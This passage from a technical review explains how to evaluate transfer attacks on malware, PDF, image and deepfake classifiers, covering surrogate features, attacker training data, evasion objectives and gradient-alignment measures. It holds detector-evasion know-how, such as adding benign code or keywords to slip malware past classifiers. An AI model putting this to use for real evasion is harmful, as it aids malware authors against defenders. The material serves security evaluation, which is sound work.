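The most extensive recent test of feature knowledge replaces the entire feature set. *REPLICANT*, from August 2026, trains surrogates and targets on three Android feature sets. One uses Drebin's 10,000 most important features. APIGraph has 11,912 features and groups API calls that do similar things. RAMDA has only 379 features, drawn from permissions, API calls and intents.

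The simulated attacker adds fragments of code taken from harmless apps, choosing them by their effect on the surrogate's features. Each fragment affects different features in each description, and the target's score depends on how the same fragments change its own features. This follows the logic of step 4, although the researchers worked out each fragment's effect in advance and ran the evaluation on feature vectors.

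The experiments tested two attacks. Sample transfer is the basic attack and makes no queries to the target. Policy transfer applies a strategy learned on the surrogate and allows up to 20 queries to the target. The control is a matched surrogate, which has the same features and type of classifier as the target but separate training data.

| Difference between surrogate and target | Sample transfer succeeds | Policy transfer succeeds |
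|---|---|---|
| Training data only (matched) | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Type of classifier | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Feature set | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| Classifier, feature set and training period | 41.3% | 73.0% |

In sample transfer, the attacker lost about 17 points from having the wrong features, roughly as much as from having the wrong type of classifier. When the attacker could query the target, the wrong features clearly hurt more. An attacker can use repeated answers to push further past a boundary that isn't where they expected, but can't make much progress with changes the target doesn't measure.

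Most of the losses were in pairs involving RAMDA. A strategy learned on RAMDA's 379 features covers only changes that affect a small part of a larger feature set. In the other direction, many changes that look useful on Drebin's features don't change RAMDA's feature values. An evaluator should test both directions, because the attacker may have fewer or more features than the defender.

These results confirm that attacks on Android detectors can work even when the attacker's features differ from the detector's, but, as in the 2017 study, the feature sets were similar. RAMDA's features are a subset of Drebin's, and APIGraph takes everything except its API features from Drebin. All three sets are also extracted from an app's files without running it. An attacker who assumed the detector used permissions when it actually recorded the app's behaviour would face a much larger mismatch, and so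 might one attacking a network intrusion detector, whose features describe traffic.

### Blurring the values

An attacker with the right list of features may still compute slightly wrong values, because the defender rounds them or the attacker's extractor has errors. When Abaid and colleagues rebuilt Drebin's extractor from its published description, their version missed the names of some app components and picked up extra API calls. These errors were probably minor, since the copy still detected 92% of malware, compared with 94% for the original.

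Data preparation can cause larger differences. Boutsikas and colleagues scaled their numerical features, replaced missing values with the median and compressed long lists of function names into a fixed number of slots. Their attacker knew all these steps. An attacker who knew only the feature names would have given the surrogate different numbers for the same file.

To simulate blurring, the evaluator keeps the feature list fixed and changes how one side computes the values. If the defender rounds, the target should train on rounded values and the surrogate on exact ones. If the attacker measures the features inaccurately, the evaluator should add errors to the surrogate's training data and to the values the attacker uses to craft the attack. Several sizes of error are worth testing. Yes-or-no features like Drebin's can't usefully be rounded, so the evaluator can flip a small random share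 of the values instead.

Rounding can also cancel an attack that looks successful on the surrogate. If a detector rounds file sizes to the nearest 10 kilobytes, adding 3 kilobytes may not change the rounded size. The experiment will miss this effect unless the defender's extractor applies the rounding to the modified file.

### Features that a network learns

Neural networks complicate the question because they learn their own features. An image network converts pixels into a series of internal representations, each a set of numbers, and classifies the image from the last one. Two networks trained on the same images generally learn different representations. So even an attacker who knows that the input consists of pixels doesn't know the features the target has learned.

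Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a simple model to show why this need not stop an attack. A network computes the score

f(x) = w·φ(x),

where x is the input, φ(x) is a list of H internal numbers and w holds the final weights. Another network mixes the internal numbers with an invertible matrix Q, meaning that the mixing can be undone, and adjusts its weights to match:

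φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw.

Reordering the internal numbers is a simple example of such mixing. The matrices cancel, so the networks give every input the same score:

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x) = f(x).

If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, both scores therefore change by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly even though the networks' internal features differ. If the attacker could instead add δ to the internal features, the first network's score would change by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which are rarely equal for an arbitrary Q.

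Gupta and colleagues also calculate how unequal an internal change's effects on the two networks are when Q is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. The most damaging change of a given size to the first network points along w. Its effect on the other network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This fraction averages zero, and half the time the change pushes the other network's score the wrong way. The fraction's typical size is about √(2/(πH)), which is 3.5% for H = 512 internal numbers.

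The proof covers only networks that compute exactly the same function, and a real surrogate never exactly matches its target. The researchers therefore trained ten networks of one standard design, ResNet18, that differed only in their random seed. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then looked for a single pattern of noise that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. Noise added to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks it wasn't designed for. Noise added to internal layers transferred much worse. Among those layers, it transferred best at the first, possibly because the networks' representations had diverged least there.

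An evaluator can therefore simulate differences in learned features by training the surrogate from a new random seed. Missing inputs have to be simulated separately, and these experiments don't test them because all ten networks received the same pixels.

Attacks can also transfer poorly when the surrogate and the target take the same input, as the single-surrogate attack on Google's file router did. Those attackers could change only ten bytes, which may have been too few to make up for small differences between the networks.

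## Simulating an attacker with different training data

An attacker who knows all the defender's features still needs examples to train a surrogate on. The evaluator can simulate this attacker by giving the surrogate the same features and learning algorithm as the target but training it on different files. The experiment uses three sets of files: the target's training set, the surrogate's training set, and the malicious files the attacker will modify. The malicious files should stay out of the target's training set, because detectors are usually more accurate on files they were trained on. They can appear in the surrogate's training set, since real attackers have copies of their own malware.

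### Six kinds of surrogate data

The table lists the main choices, from the most to the least favourable to the attacker.

| Surrogate data | What the evaluator assumes | Example for a PDF malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| The target's training set | The attacker has all of the defender's files | The defender used a public collection |
| A subset of it | The attacker has some of the defender's files | The defender added private files to a public collection |
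| A disjoint split of one dataset | The attacker has other files that someone gathered in the same way | The evaluator divides one collection at random |
| An independently collected set | The attacker finds and labels examples of the same classes | Malware from a different archive, and legitimate files from a different company |
| Related data | The attacker only has examples from a similar task | Word documents instead of PDFs |
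| Data with different classes | The attacker doesn't know the target's categories | The detector names malware families, and the attacker has examples of other families |

The choices are ranked by how closely the attacker's data resembles the defender's, which may not match how well the attacks succeed. An attacker with 50 of the defender's own files could well do worse than one who has collected 10,000 other files.

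Researchers also draw the lines between these choices in different places. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on model stealing, in which an attacker queries an image classifier and trains a copy on its answers. They sort the attacker's data into four categories:

- Original data comes from the same distribution as the target's training data.
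- Problem-domain data fits the same task but has a different distribution.
- Non-problem-domain data fits neither the task nor the distribution.
- In data-free attacks, the attacker trains the copy without any real images, usually on the output of an image generator.

Oliynyk and colleagues call the attacker's half of a split dataset "original data", even though it contains none of the defender's training images. They acknowledge that others reserve the term for the actual training set. An evaluator should therefore name the category and also state which files the attacker and defender share.

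An attacker who steals a model using unrelated or generated images must query the target to label them. Evasion can sometimes work without such labels. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* mentions work by Naseer and colleagues (2019), who computed image changes on paintings, cartoons or medical scans and used them to fool classifiers of ordinary photographs.

The review found that researchers had studied problem-domain data the least, although it may be the most practical choice for attacking an image classifier. It also notes that evaluators tend to overlook the knowledge an attacker gets from a pretrained network. Many attackers would start from a public network already trained on millions of photographs, and those photographs may resemble the target's data. Papers often don't report whether the surrogate started this way.

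### Overlap and sample size

If an evaluator reduces the overlap between the two training sets by deleting files from the attacker's set, the surrogate also has less data to learn from. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by training every model on half of the available images. The target and the surrogate used the same half for complete overlap and different halves for no overlap. If each side has n files and they share a fraction r of them, an experiment needs (2 − r)n distinct files. With 30,000 files on each side, that means 45,000 for half overlap and 60,000 for none.

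The attacker's and defender's training sets can overlap even if they are drawn independently. If each takes n files at random from a pool of N, they share a fraction n/N of their files on average. Two draws of 30,000 apps from a pool of 127,000 would have about 24% of their apps in common.

To test how much data the attacker needs, the evaluator can train surrogates on increasingly large sets, such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 files. Each set should contain the smaller ones, so that a difference between two sizes doesn't come from drawing a new random sample. The evaluator should then repeat the whole series with new samples, because results from small sets vary the most.

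The evaluator should report how many of the attacker's training examples are malicious, as well as the total. In their 2013 study of PDF malware, Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker 100 files from a collection that was half malicious, so about 50 of them were malicious. In the Android collection that Demontis and colleagues used, only 4.4% of the apps were malicious, so a random sample of 100 would contain about four malicious apps.

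### Checking for duplicates

A split meant to be disjoint will partly overlap if copies of the same file end up on both sides. These duplicates are easy to miss because public collections contain files from one another. For some tests, Demontis and colleagues replaced their malicious test apps with about 1,500 from other archives, to see how well a detector trained on one collection recognised malware from elsewhere. They note that some of the new apps were also in the original collection.

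A reasonable check has four steps.

1. Compare cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file's whole contents, to find identical files.
2. Compare feature vectors, since two different files can have identical values for every feature the classifier uses.
3. Look for near-copies, such as variants of one malicious app or neighbouring frames of a video.
4. Put each group of near-copies entirely on one side of the split.

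As an example of the last step, *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* splits its data by video rather than by image, so that frames of the same person don't end up in both the training and test sets.

Removing every duplicate isn't always realistic, because an attacker who collects data independently may find some of the defender's files by chance. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, some researchers delete the overlap, while others keep it and report its size. Running the attack with and without the shared files would show whether they affect the results.

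### 100 PDF files

In the 2013 experiment, Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious PDFs from Contagio, a public malware archive, and 500 legitimate ones from the web. They randomly split the collection into training and test halves five times. For each target they trained five surrogates, each on 100 files from the test half, and averaged the results.

They tested three types of classifier: a linear SVM, an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, and a neural network. The RBF SVM scores a file by its similarity to training examples, so the boundary between its classes can curve. The table also shows the effect of the extra term that pulled malicious files towards the legitimate ones.

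| Target | Attack on the score alone, perfect knowledge | Effect of the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Nearly always succeeded after 5 to 10 added keywords | Fewer successes for a given number of additions |
| RBF SVM | Needed more additions than the linear SVM | Many more successes for at least one setting |
| Neural network | Often got stuck, because small changes barely moved the score | Many more successes, with perfect or limited knowledge |

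For all three types of classifier, attacks that targeted only the score were almost as effective when the attacker had only the surrogate as when the attacker had perfect knowledge. The small difference is not very informative for the neural networks, because the attack often failed even with perfect knowledge.

The results for the linear SVM suggest why 100 files were enough. The best attack on a linear classifier keeps adding the keyword with the most negative weight until its count reaches a limit, which was 100 here. If five to ten additions are enough to evade the classifier, the attacker needs to find only one good keyword. In most cases that keyword was /Linearized, which appears mainly in legitimate files. A surrogate can identify it even if most of the other weights are wrong.

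### 30,000 Android apps

Demontis and colleagues gave their attacker far more data. From 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, they drew 60,000 at random, trained the target on half of these and the surrogate on the other half, and kept the remaining 67,000 or so for testing. They repeated the procedure ten times and measured how much malware the target detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps.

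The experiments compared Drebin's standard linear SVM with a version that limits the size of each weight, so that no single feature can change the score by much. With perfect knowledge, the attacker reduced the standard detector's detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but needed fifteen changes to do the same to the version with limited weights. In the limited-knowledge attacks, that version's detection rate also fell more gradually than those of the other detectors as the number of changes increased.

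The mimicry attack, which uses the same 30,000 apps without training a classifier, worked less well than the attacks that used a classifier's weights. But after many changes, the modified malware had nearly the same features as harmless apps, so no classifier that relied on those features could have separated them well.

The design favored the attacker. The surrogate set was as large as the target's training set, came from the same collection, and had labels from the same antivirus scanners. The researchers also used the target's training data to choose the 10,000 most informative features and gave the attacker the list. The experiment therefore tested the effect of having a different random sample from the same collection.

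### DUMB: source, architecture and balance

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) addresses several of these generous assumptions at once. DUMB stands for Dataset soUrces, Model architecture and Balance. Balance is the proportion of training examples in each class, which the attacker may not know. A defender with few examples of spam might discard legitimate mail to make the classes equal in size. The attacker and defender can match or differ on each of the three, which gives eight cases.

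| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different |

The researchers tested these cases on three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, with an average of 14,264 images per set. They removed an average of 254 duplicates and 1,854 unsuitable images from each set, then kept 10,000 images per set. They describe removing duplicates within each set but not between them, so a picture that both search engines found could have ended up in both sets.

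Each class had 3,500 training images. To create an imbalance, the researchers kept all the images of one class and reduced the other to 2,334, 1,500 or 875, which made the smaller class 40%, 30% or 20% of the total. Two sources, four levels of balance and three architectures gave 24 models per task, or 72 in all. Every model served as both surrogate and target. The researchers ran 12,960 tests, using seven surrogate-based attacks and six simple image transformations, such as blurring.

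Architecture mattered most. The attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, and almost failed otherwise. The strongest attack fooled the men-and-women classifiers nearly every time in four of the eight cases, apparently the four with matching architectures, and two of those involved different image sources. On that task, changing the search engine seems to have weakened the attack much less than changing the architecture did.

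Simple transformations did better than attacks that used a surrogate in 79 of 336 comparisons on bicycles and motorbikes, 81 on cats and dogs, and 101 on men and women, mostly when the architectures differed. An evaluator should therefore include simple transformations as a baseline, because a surrogate that does no better than blurring hasn't helped the attacker.

The effect of class balance depended on which class the attacker wanted to disguise. When only 20% of the target's training images belonged to one class, attackers could easily make images of that class look like the other, whatever the balance of their own data. Making images of the larger class look like the smaller one was very difficult. This matters for malware detection, where malicious files are often the smaller class and the attacker wants them to pass as harmless.

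#### Problems with the comparison

The design makes it hard to measure how much using different training data reduces the attack's success. Each task had only one model for each combination of source, architecture and balance, so when all three matched, the surrogate was the target itself and the attacker had perfect knowledge. Part of the drop from C1 to the other cases therefore comes from attacking a separate network. Training a second model with the same settings and a new random seed would have shown how large that part was.

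The researchers attacked only images that the surrogate had classified correctly. The target may have misclassified some of these even without an attack, particularly those from the other search engine. This could inflate success rates on difficult tasks, and may partly explain why attacks transferred well to the men-and-women classifiers, which already made more errors.

The statistical test of dataset source compares Bing-trained surrogates attacking Google-trained targets with the reverse. The results were nearly the same on cats and dogs, but on men and women the Google-trained targets were easier to fool. The paper reports its significant result for cats and dogs, which doesn't fit this description and is presumably a mistake. The test can't show how much an attacker loses by using a different source, because the surrogate and target had different sources in both directions.

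Models with the same architecture probably also started from the same pretrained weights, because the researchers adapted existing networks rather than designing new ones. If so, an attacker's model trained on different data still shared most of its training history with the target, which could help explain why the image source appeared to matter so little.

### Deepfake detectors

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies four of the eight cases to five detectors of faked faces, keeping class balance the same. The researchers trained all the detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated videos, and attacked images from it and a second collection, Celeb-DF-V2. Three attacks had the following success rates.

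| Attack | C1: same detector | C3: different detector | C5: same detector, other images | C7: different detector, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, changes the image in several small steps | 99.6% | 89.8% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| FGSM, changes it in one step | 71.7% | 56.5% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| FPBA, also targets frequency patterns | 85.8% | 59.9% | 45.5% | 51.5% |

The researchers' "cross-dataset" cases change the images under attack, but the surrogate and target were both trained on FaceForensics++. In C5, the attacker used the target itself. The experiment therefore doesn't test an attacker who had to train a surrogate on different data, although the researchers conclude that attackers can do serious damage without the defender's data distribution.

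The results on Celeb-DF-V2 are also hard to interpret. Attacks computed on other detectors did slightly better than attacks computed on the target, which is odd if knowing the target's parameters helps. Ordinary errors may explain part of this, because the researchers count an attack as successful whenever the detector misclassifies the changed image. A detector that guessed at random would therefore give a 50% success rate. Without any attack, the chance that a detector scored a random fake higher than a random real image was 95.4% on FaceForensics++ but only 79.8% on Celeb-DF-V2. An evaluator can avoid this problem by attacking only images that the target classifies correctly, or by subtracting the target's error rate on the unchanged images.

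The deepfake study also tests adversarial training, a defence that adds attacked images to the training set. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) had already extended DUMB to this defence and, according to the deepfake study, revealed significant gaps in robustness to transfer attacks. The deepfake researchers followed the same procedure, training new detectors on 80% ordinary and 20% attacked images.

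When they trained each detector on all three attacks, the average success rate in C1 fell from 85.7% to 1.1%. On Celeb-DF-V2, with the same architecture, it rose from 53% to 59.1%. A defender who tested only on images from the training collection would have missed this. (Even the 1.1% is optimistic, because the researchers prepared the attacks on the undefended detectors. An attacker with the new parameters could have prepared a better one.)

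### Classes the attacker doesn't know

An attacker may also be wrong about which classes the target uses. Richards and colleagues give malware families as an example. Antivirus products name and define these families differently, and the lists keep changing. An attacker who can't query the target product has to guess its list. Two-class detectors can have a milder version of this problem, for instance if the defender counts adware as malicious and the attacker doesn't.

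To simulate an attacker with different training data, the researchers trained the target and the attacker's surrogate on half of a dataset's classes each. If the dataset had 100 classes, each model got 50, and the models could share anything from a couple of classes to all of them. Within the shared classes, the researchers varied how many training images the models had in common, from none to all. Both models had the same architecture. The researchers measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy on the shared classes, so that errors it made before the attack didn't count.

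They ran each combination five times on four image datasets and calculated how strongly success correlated with each kind of overlap. A correlation near 1 means more overlap consistently went with more success, and a negative correlation means more overlap went with less success.

| Dataset | Number of classes | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
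| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On the two larger datasets, sharing images helped the attacker, as expected. On CIFAR-10, sharing was associated with less success, and the attack worked better when no images were shared than when all were. The researchers have no explanation for these differences. An evaluator therefore can't assume that less overlap always means a weaker attack.

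On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results also varied more between runs when the models shared few classes, so an attacker with only one attempt would find it hard to predict whether the attack would work. An evaluator should therefore average results over several pairs of class lists.

Richards and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by hiding a random selection of the surrogate's class outputs at each step of the attack and averaging the resulting image changes over 100 such selections. This kept the attack from depending on one convenient class. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the number of shared classes then made almost no difference to the attack's success, which rose with the proportion of shared images. They suggest testing this attack with few shared classes and no shared images to get a lower bound on the attacker's success. The bound is empirical and assumes that the attacker has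 the right architecture. It also takes a lot of computation, since the masked attacks used about 3,700 GPU hours.

### Why random splits can overstate transfer

Most of the attackers in these experiments had data from the defender's own collection. A rough model of a linear detector shows why that helps. Suppose the target's weights are

w = t + c + e,

where t reflects real differences between malicious and harmless files, c reflects peculiarities of the collection, and e comes from the random choice of training files. A surrogate trained on another part of the same collection has the weights t + c + e′. It has different sampling noise but has learned the same peculiarities. An attacker who gathered files elsewhere would get t + c′ + e′. If the attack exploits c, it transfers in the random-split experiment and may fail in practice.

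In the PDF experiment, the large weight of the keyword /Linearized may partly reflect where the researchers found their files. The keyword marks a PDF arranged so that a browser can display the first page before the rest has downloaded. Such PDFs are presumably common on the web, where the legitimate files came from, while the malicious files came from an archive. An attacker whose legitimate files came from office email might not have discovered the keyword's importance, and a detector trained on such files might not have relied on it.

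A random split also gives the attacker and defender the same mixture of old and new files. In practice, the defender may have stopped collecting a year before the attacker started, and malware changes over time. *REPLICANT* included a different training period in its hardest test of Android detectors, but it also changed the features and the type of classifier, so its results don't isolate the effect of time.

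The target and the surrogate also share a labelling method. Demontis and colleagues treated an app as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it, and as harmless if none did. If every scanner missed a malware family, both classifiers would learn to treat that family as harmless, and the attacker would find the defender's blind spot without having to guess it. An attacker who labelled the apps independently might not make the same error.

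Mistakes in collecting or cleaning the data also make the attacker's and defender's data more alike when both sets share them. Even in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, the same researchers checked both image sets by hand during cleaning, which they acknowledge may have removed some of the normal difference between an attacker's data and a defender's.

A random split is still useful as a control. The evaluator can compare it with a surrogate set of the same size from another source, then with sets from another period or with independent labels, changing one thing at a time. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time with a random split and 40% with files from another archive, changing the archive lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points.

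## Building the surrogate and transferring the attack

After the evaluator decides which features and training data the attacker has, the attacker must train a surrogate and use it to find changes that will also fool the target. The surrogate doesn't have to be an outstanding detector, but it must show which changes to a file lower the score.

Most attacks use the surrogate's gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature, to decide how to change a file. For a linear classifier with the score w·x + b, the gradient is the weight vector w, which is the same for every file. For an RBF SVM or a neural network, the gradient depends on the file, so the attacker recomputes it after every step. A decision tree has no useful gradient, because its output stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. An attacker who faces a random forest therefore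 usually trains a smoother classifier as the surrogate.

An attacker can choose among the smooth classifiers by comparing their accuracy with the target's. In their attacks on Drebin, Abaid and colleagues mostly used logistic regression, whose accuracy was closest to the target's. Accuracy is only a rough guide, though, because two classifiers can agree on nearly every ordinary file and still respond differently when someone changes a file.

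### The evasion objective

Let g(x) be the target's score for a file with feature values x, and ĝ(x) the surrogate's score. Both classifiers label a file malicious if its score is above zero. In the simplest attack, the attacker starts with a malicious file x⁰ and searches for the file with the lowest ĝ(x) within a distance d_max of x⁰.

On a nonlinear surrogate this can go wrong. The attack may drift into a region where the surrogate had no training examples, malicious or harmless. Nothing in the training constrained the score there, so a low score from the surrogate says little about the target. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that favours regions dense in harmless files. Their attacker minimises

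F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

The sum runs over the attacker's n harmless files xᵢ. The function k is largest when x equals xᵢ and shrinks towards zero as they move apart, and h sets how quickly it shrinks. For example, if k is exp(−d/h) and h is 10, a harmless file 10 changes away contributes 0.37 to the sum and one 50 changes away contributes less than 0.01. The weight λ sets how strongly the attack favours regions near harmless files, and λ = 0 gives the simple attack again.

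The attack then runs as follows.

1. Start at the malicious file x⁰.
2. Take a small step in the direction that lowers F fastest.
3. If the new point is further than d_max from x⁰, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until F barely changes.

If the features are counts, a gradient step can produce an impossible value such as 2.3 comments. The attacker then looks for a nearby feasible file that lowers F as much as possible.

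The stopping rule in step 4 helps explain why attacks on neural networks stalled in the 2013 experiments. The gradient of the networks in that study contains the factor g(1 − g), where g is a score between 0 and 1. This factor is 0.25 when the score is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when the score is 0.999. A score near 1 therefore hardly changes at first, and the attack may stop before it makes progress. The extra term gives the attack a direction to follow while the score is barely changing.

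The term makes the attack's route less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same surrogate score. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* dropped the term and instead ran the attack twice, once from the malicious file and once from a harmless file moved to the nearest point that the attacker could reach. This also reduces the risk of getting stuck, and there is no λ or h to tune.

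### Why the attack needs a margin

An attack that minimizes the surrogate's score usually needs more changes than one that stops just across the surrogate's boundary, but it transfers better because the surrogate's score only estimates the target's. If the estimate is off by at most Δ for the changed file, the file evades the target once ĝ(x) falls below −Δ.

The attacker doesn't know Δ, and Δ may grow as the file changes. In the toy PDF detector, the error grew by 3.9 between seven and twenty added comments, but the surrogate's score fell by 10.4, so the attack still worked. With a nonlinear surrogate, the attacker can be less sure that the score will fall by more than the error grows, particularly far from the surrogate's training data. This is another reason to stay near known harmless files.

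### Transfer to a linear target

For linear classifiers, the cost of an imperfect surrogate can be calculated exactly. Suppose the target's score is g(x) = w·x + b and the surrogate has the weights v. The attacker can make a change of length e, measured as ordinary straight-line distance. The change that lowers the surrogate's score fastest points directly against its weights:

δ = −e v/|v|.

The target's score then changes by

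w·δ = −e (w·v)/|v| = −e |w| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and v. With perfect knowledge, v = w and the cosine is 1, so the score falls by the full e|w|. Any other surrogate achieves only a fraction of this, and the fraction is the cosine. If the cosine is negative, the attack raises the target's score. The length of v doesn't matter, so a surrogate whose weights are all twice too large produces the same attack.

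In this example, the target has weights w = (3, 4, 0), so |w| = 5. A malicious file has a score of 4, and e = 1. The three features are continuous and independent, and the attacker can change each one freely in either direction.

| What the attacker has | Surrogate weights v | Cosine | Drop in the target's score | Final score | Step needed to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | (3, 4, 0) | 1 | 5 | −1, evades | 0.80 |
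| Feature 2 missing | (3, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 1, fails | 1.33 |
| First two weights swapped | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 | 4.8 | −0.8, evades | 0.83 |
| Weights shifted by one place | (0, 3, 4) | 0.48 | 2.4 | 1.6, fails | 1.67 |

Swapping the first two weights does little harm to the attack because the two weights are similar. If the target's weights had been (5, 0, 0), the same swap would have given a cosine of zero, and the attack would have had no effect. Whether an attack fails also depends on the permitted distance. With e = 2, all four attackers would evade this target.

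The row with the missing feature is a little optimistic because it keeps the surrogate's other weights unchanged. A surrogate trained without feature 2 may put weight on another feature that tends to accompany it. If that is feature 3, the surrogate might end up with v = (3, 0, 4). The attacker then wastes most of the step on feature 3, which has no weight in the target, and the target's score falls by only 1.8.

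The attack in this example also requires lowering features 1 and 2, so an attacker who could only add content, as in the PDF and Android experiments, would fail even with perfect knowledge. The example assumes that the features are independent. If lowering one could raise another, the calculation would have to include that effect.

The distance measure also affects which errors matter. Android features are usually present or absent, so researchers limit the total number of changes. The best attack on a linear surrogate then changes only the features with the largest weights. In the example, an attacker with perfect knowledge who can make one unit of change would change feature 2 and lower the score by 4. The attacker with the swapped weights would change feature 1 and lower it by 3. The swap reduces the attack's effect by 25%, compared with only 4% under straight-line distance, because the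 attacker's success now depends on ranking the top features correctly.

### A bound for other classifiers

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, presented at a security conference in 2019, extends this argument to nonlinear classifiers. It describes an attack by the target's loss ℓ, which for a malicious file is just the negative of the score, so raising the loss means lowering the score. For a small change, a nonlinear function is approximately linear, and its gradient takes the place of the weights. If the attacker makes the best change of length ε against the surrogate's loss ℓ̂, the target's loss rises by about

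Δℓ = ε (∇ℓ̂·∇ℓ)/|∇ℓ̂| ≤ ε |∇ℓ|.

The right-hand side is the increase an attacker with perfect knowledge would achieve, so it's an upper limit on transfer. The limit holds only where the linear approximation is accurate, which is for small changes or for classifiers whose score is nearly linear.

The researchers derive two measures from this formula and add another for how stable the surrogate is.

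| Measure | Definition | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size, S | \|∇ℓ\|, computed on the target | How vulnerable the target is to any attack, whatever the surrogate |
| Gradient alignment, R | The cosine of the angle between ∇ℓ̂ and ∇ℓ | How much of the perfect-knowledge effect the surrogate achieves |
| Loss variability, V | The variance of ℓ̂ when the surrogate is trained on different samples | How much the attack depends on which examples the attacker happened to collect |

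For straight-line distance, the estimated increase in loss is ε × S × R. V isn't in the formula, but it matters because an attacker optimises against a single surrogate. If another sample of training data would have produced a very different loss, the change that works best on this surrogate may be useless against any other model.

An evaluator has both models, so can compute all three. R is particularly convenient because it requires no simulated attack. A real attacker can estimate V by training several surrogates on different samples, but can't compute S or R without the target's gradient. S and V are comparable only between classifiers trained with the same algorithm, so a linear SVM with a larger gradient than a neural network isn't necessarily easier to fool.

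### Digits and Android apps

To test the measures, the researchers trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The target and surrogate training sets each had 5,900 images, with none in common, and the attacker made no queries. The attacks could change every pixel a little, within a limit on total distance. The researchers trained two versions of each of five algorithms, one with weak regularisation and one with strong. Regularisation is a training penalty, usually on large weights, that makes the classifier's score vary more smoothly. They crafted attacks against all ten surrogates and tested them on targets of the same ten types and on two random forests.

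Regularisation affected both the attacker and the defender. When the attacker had perfect knowledge and could make changes of length 1, a weakly regularised linear SVM misclassified 96% of the images, and a strongly regularised one misclassified 19%. But at length 5, direct attacks made every target misclassify every image.

Strongly regularised classifiers were also the better surrogates. The table gives the average error of the twelve targets after changes of length 2. Without an attack, the targets' error was between 1% and 3%.

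| Surrogate algorithm | Weak regularisation, all surrogate data | Strong regularisation, all surrogate data | Weak, a fifth of the data | Strong, a fifth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22% | 69% | 41% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% | 51% | 57% |
| Ridge classifier (also linear) | 21% | 43% | 18% | 39% |
| RBF SVM | 57% | 68% | 57% | 64% |
| Neural network | 56% | 66% | 55% | 58% |

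With strong regularisation, an attacker with 1,180 images did nearly as well as one with 5,900. The weakly regularised linear SVM and logistic regression did better with less data, possibly because the penalty has a fixed size while the total training error grows with the number of examples, so a larger training set weakens the regularisation further.

In evasion, a surrogate can work better when its settings differ from the target's. Against the weakly regularised linear SVM, a surrogate with the same settings caused 27% error at length 2, while a strongly regularised one caused 80%. The strongly regularised surrogate did better because it was more closely aligned with the target, with a cosine of 0.32. Two weakly regularised linear SVMs trained on different images had an average cosine of only 0.14, even though they had the same features, algorithm and settings. Two strongly regularised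 SVMs reached 0.88.

Across all surrogate-target pairs, alignment correlated at 0.91 with the share of the perfect-knowledge error that the transferred attack achieved. This strongly supports using the cosine to compare surrogates.

The smoother surrogates also took larger changes to fool. For two example digits, the smallest changes that fooled the strongly regularised linear SVM had lengths of 1.7 and 2.35, compared with 0.45 and 0.95 for the weakly regularised SVM. A jagged score has dips close to the original image, and an attack on the surrogate can settle in a dip that the target doesn't have.

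The researchers repeated the experiment on Drebin's Android data with 5,000 features, letting the attacker add up to 30 features to each malicious app. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless apps. Attacks built on the strongly regularised linear SVM got 62% of the malware past the targets on average, compared with 43% for the weakly regularised one. For neural networks the rates were closer, at 62% and 58%. The correlation between alignment and relative success, measured at five added features, fell to 0.69, which is still substantial. The cosine formula assumes a limit on straight-line distance, whereas this attack was limited by the number of features added.

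These experiments therefore support the advice to use a strongly regularised surrogate well when the attacker has similar data. Regularisation reduces differences that come from the random choice of training examples. It wouldn't remove differences that come from using another data source, a case the experiments didn't test. An evaluator who simulates independently collected data should try several levels of regularisation and report the best result.

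### Random forests as targets

The digit and Android experiments gave opposite results for random forests. On the digits, transferred attacks with changes of length 1 raised the forests' error to between 43% and 54%, far more than for any other target. On Drebin, the forests missed about 5% of the malware before the attack and at most 15% after 30 additions.

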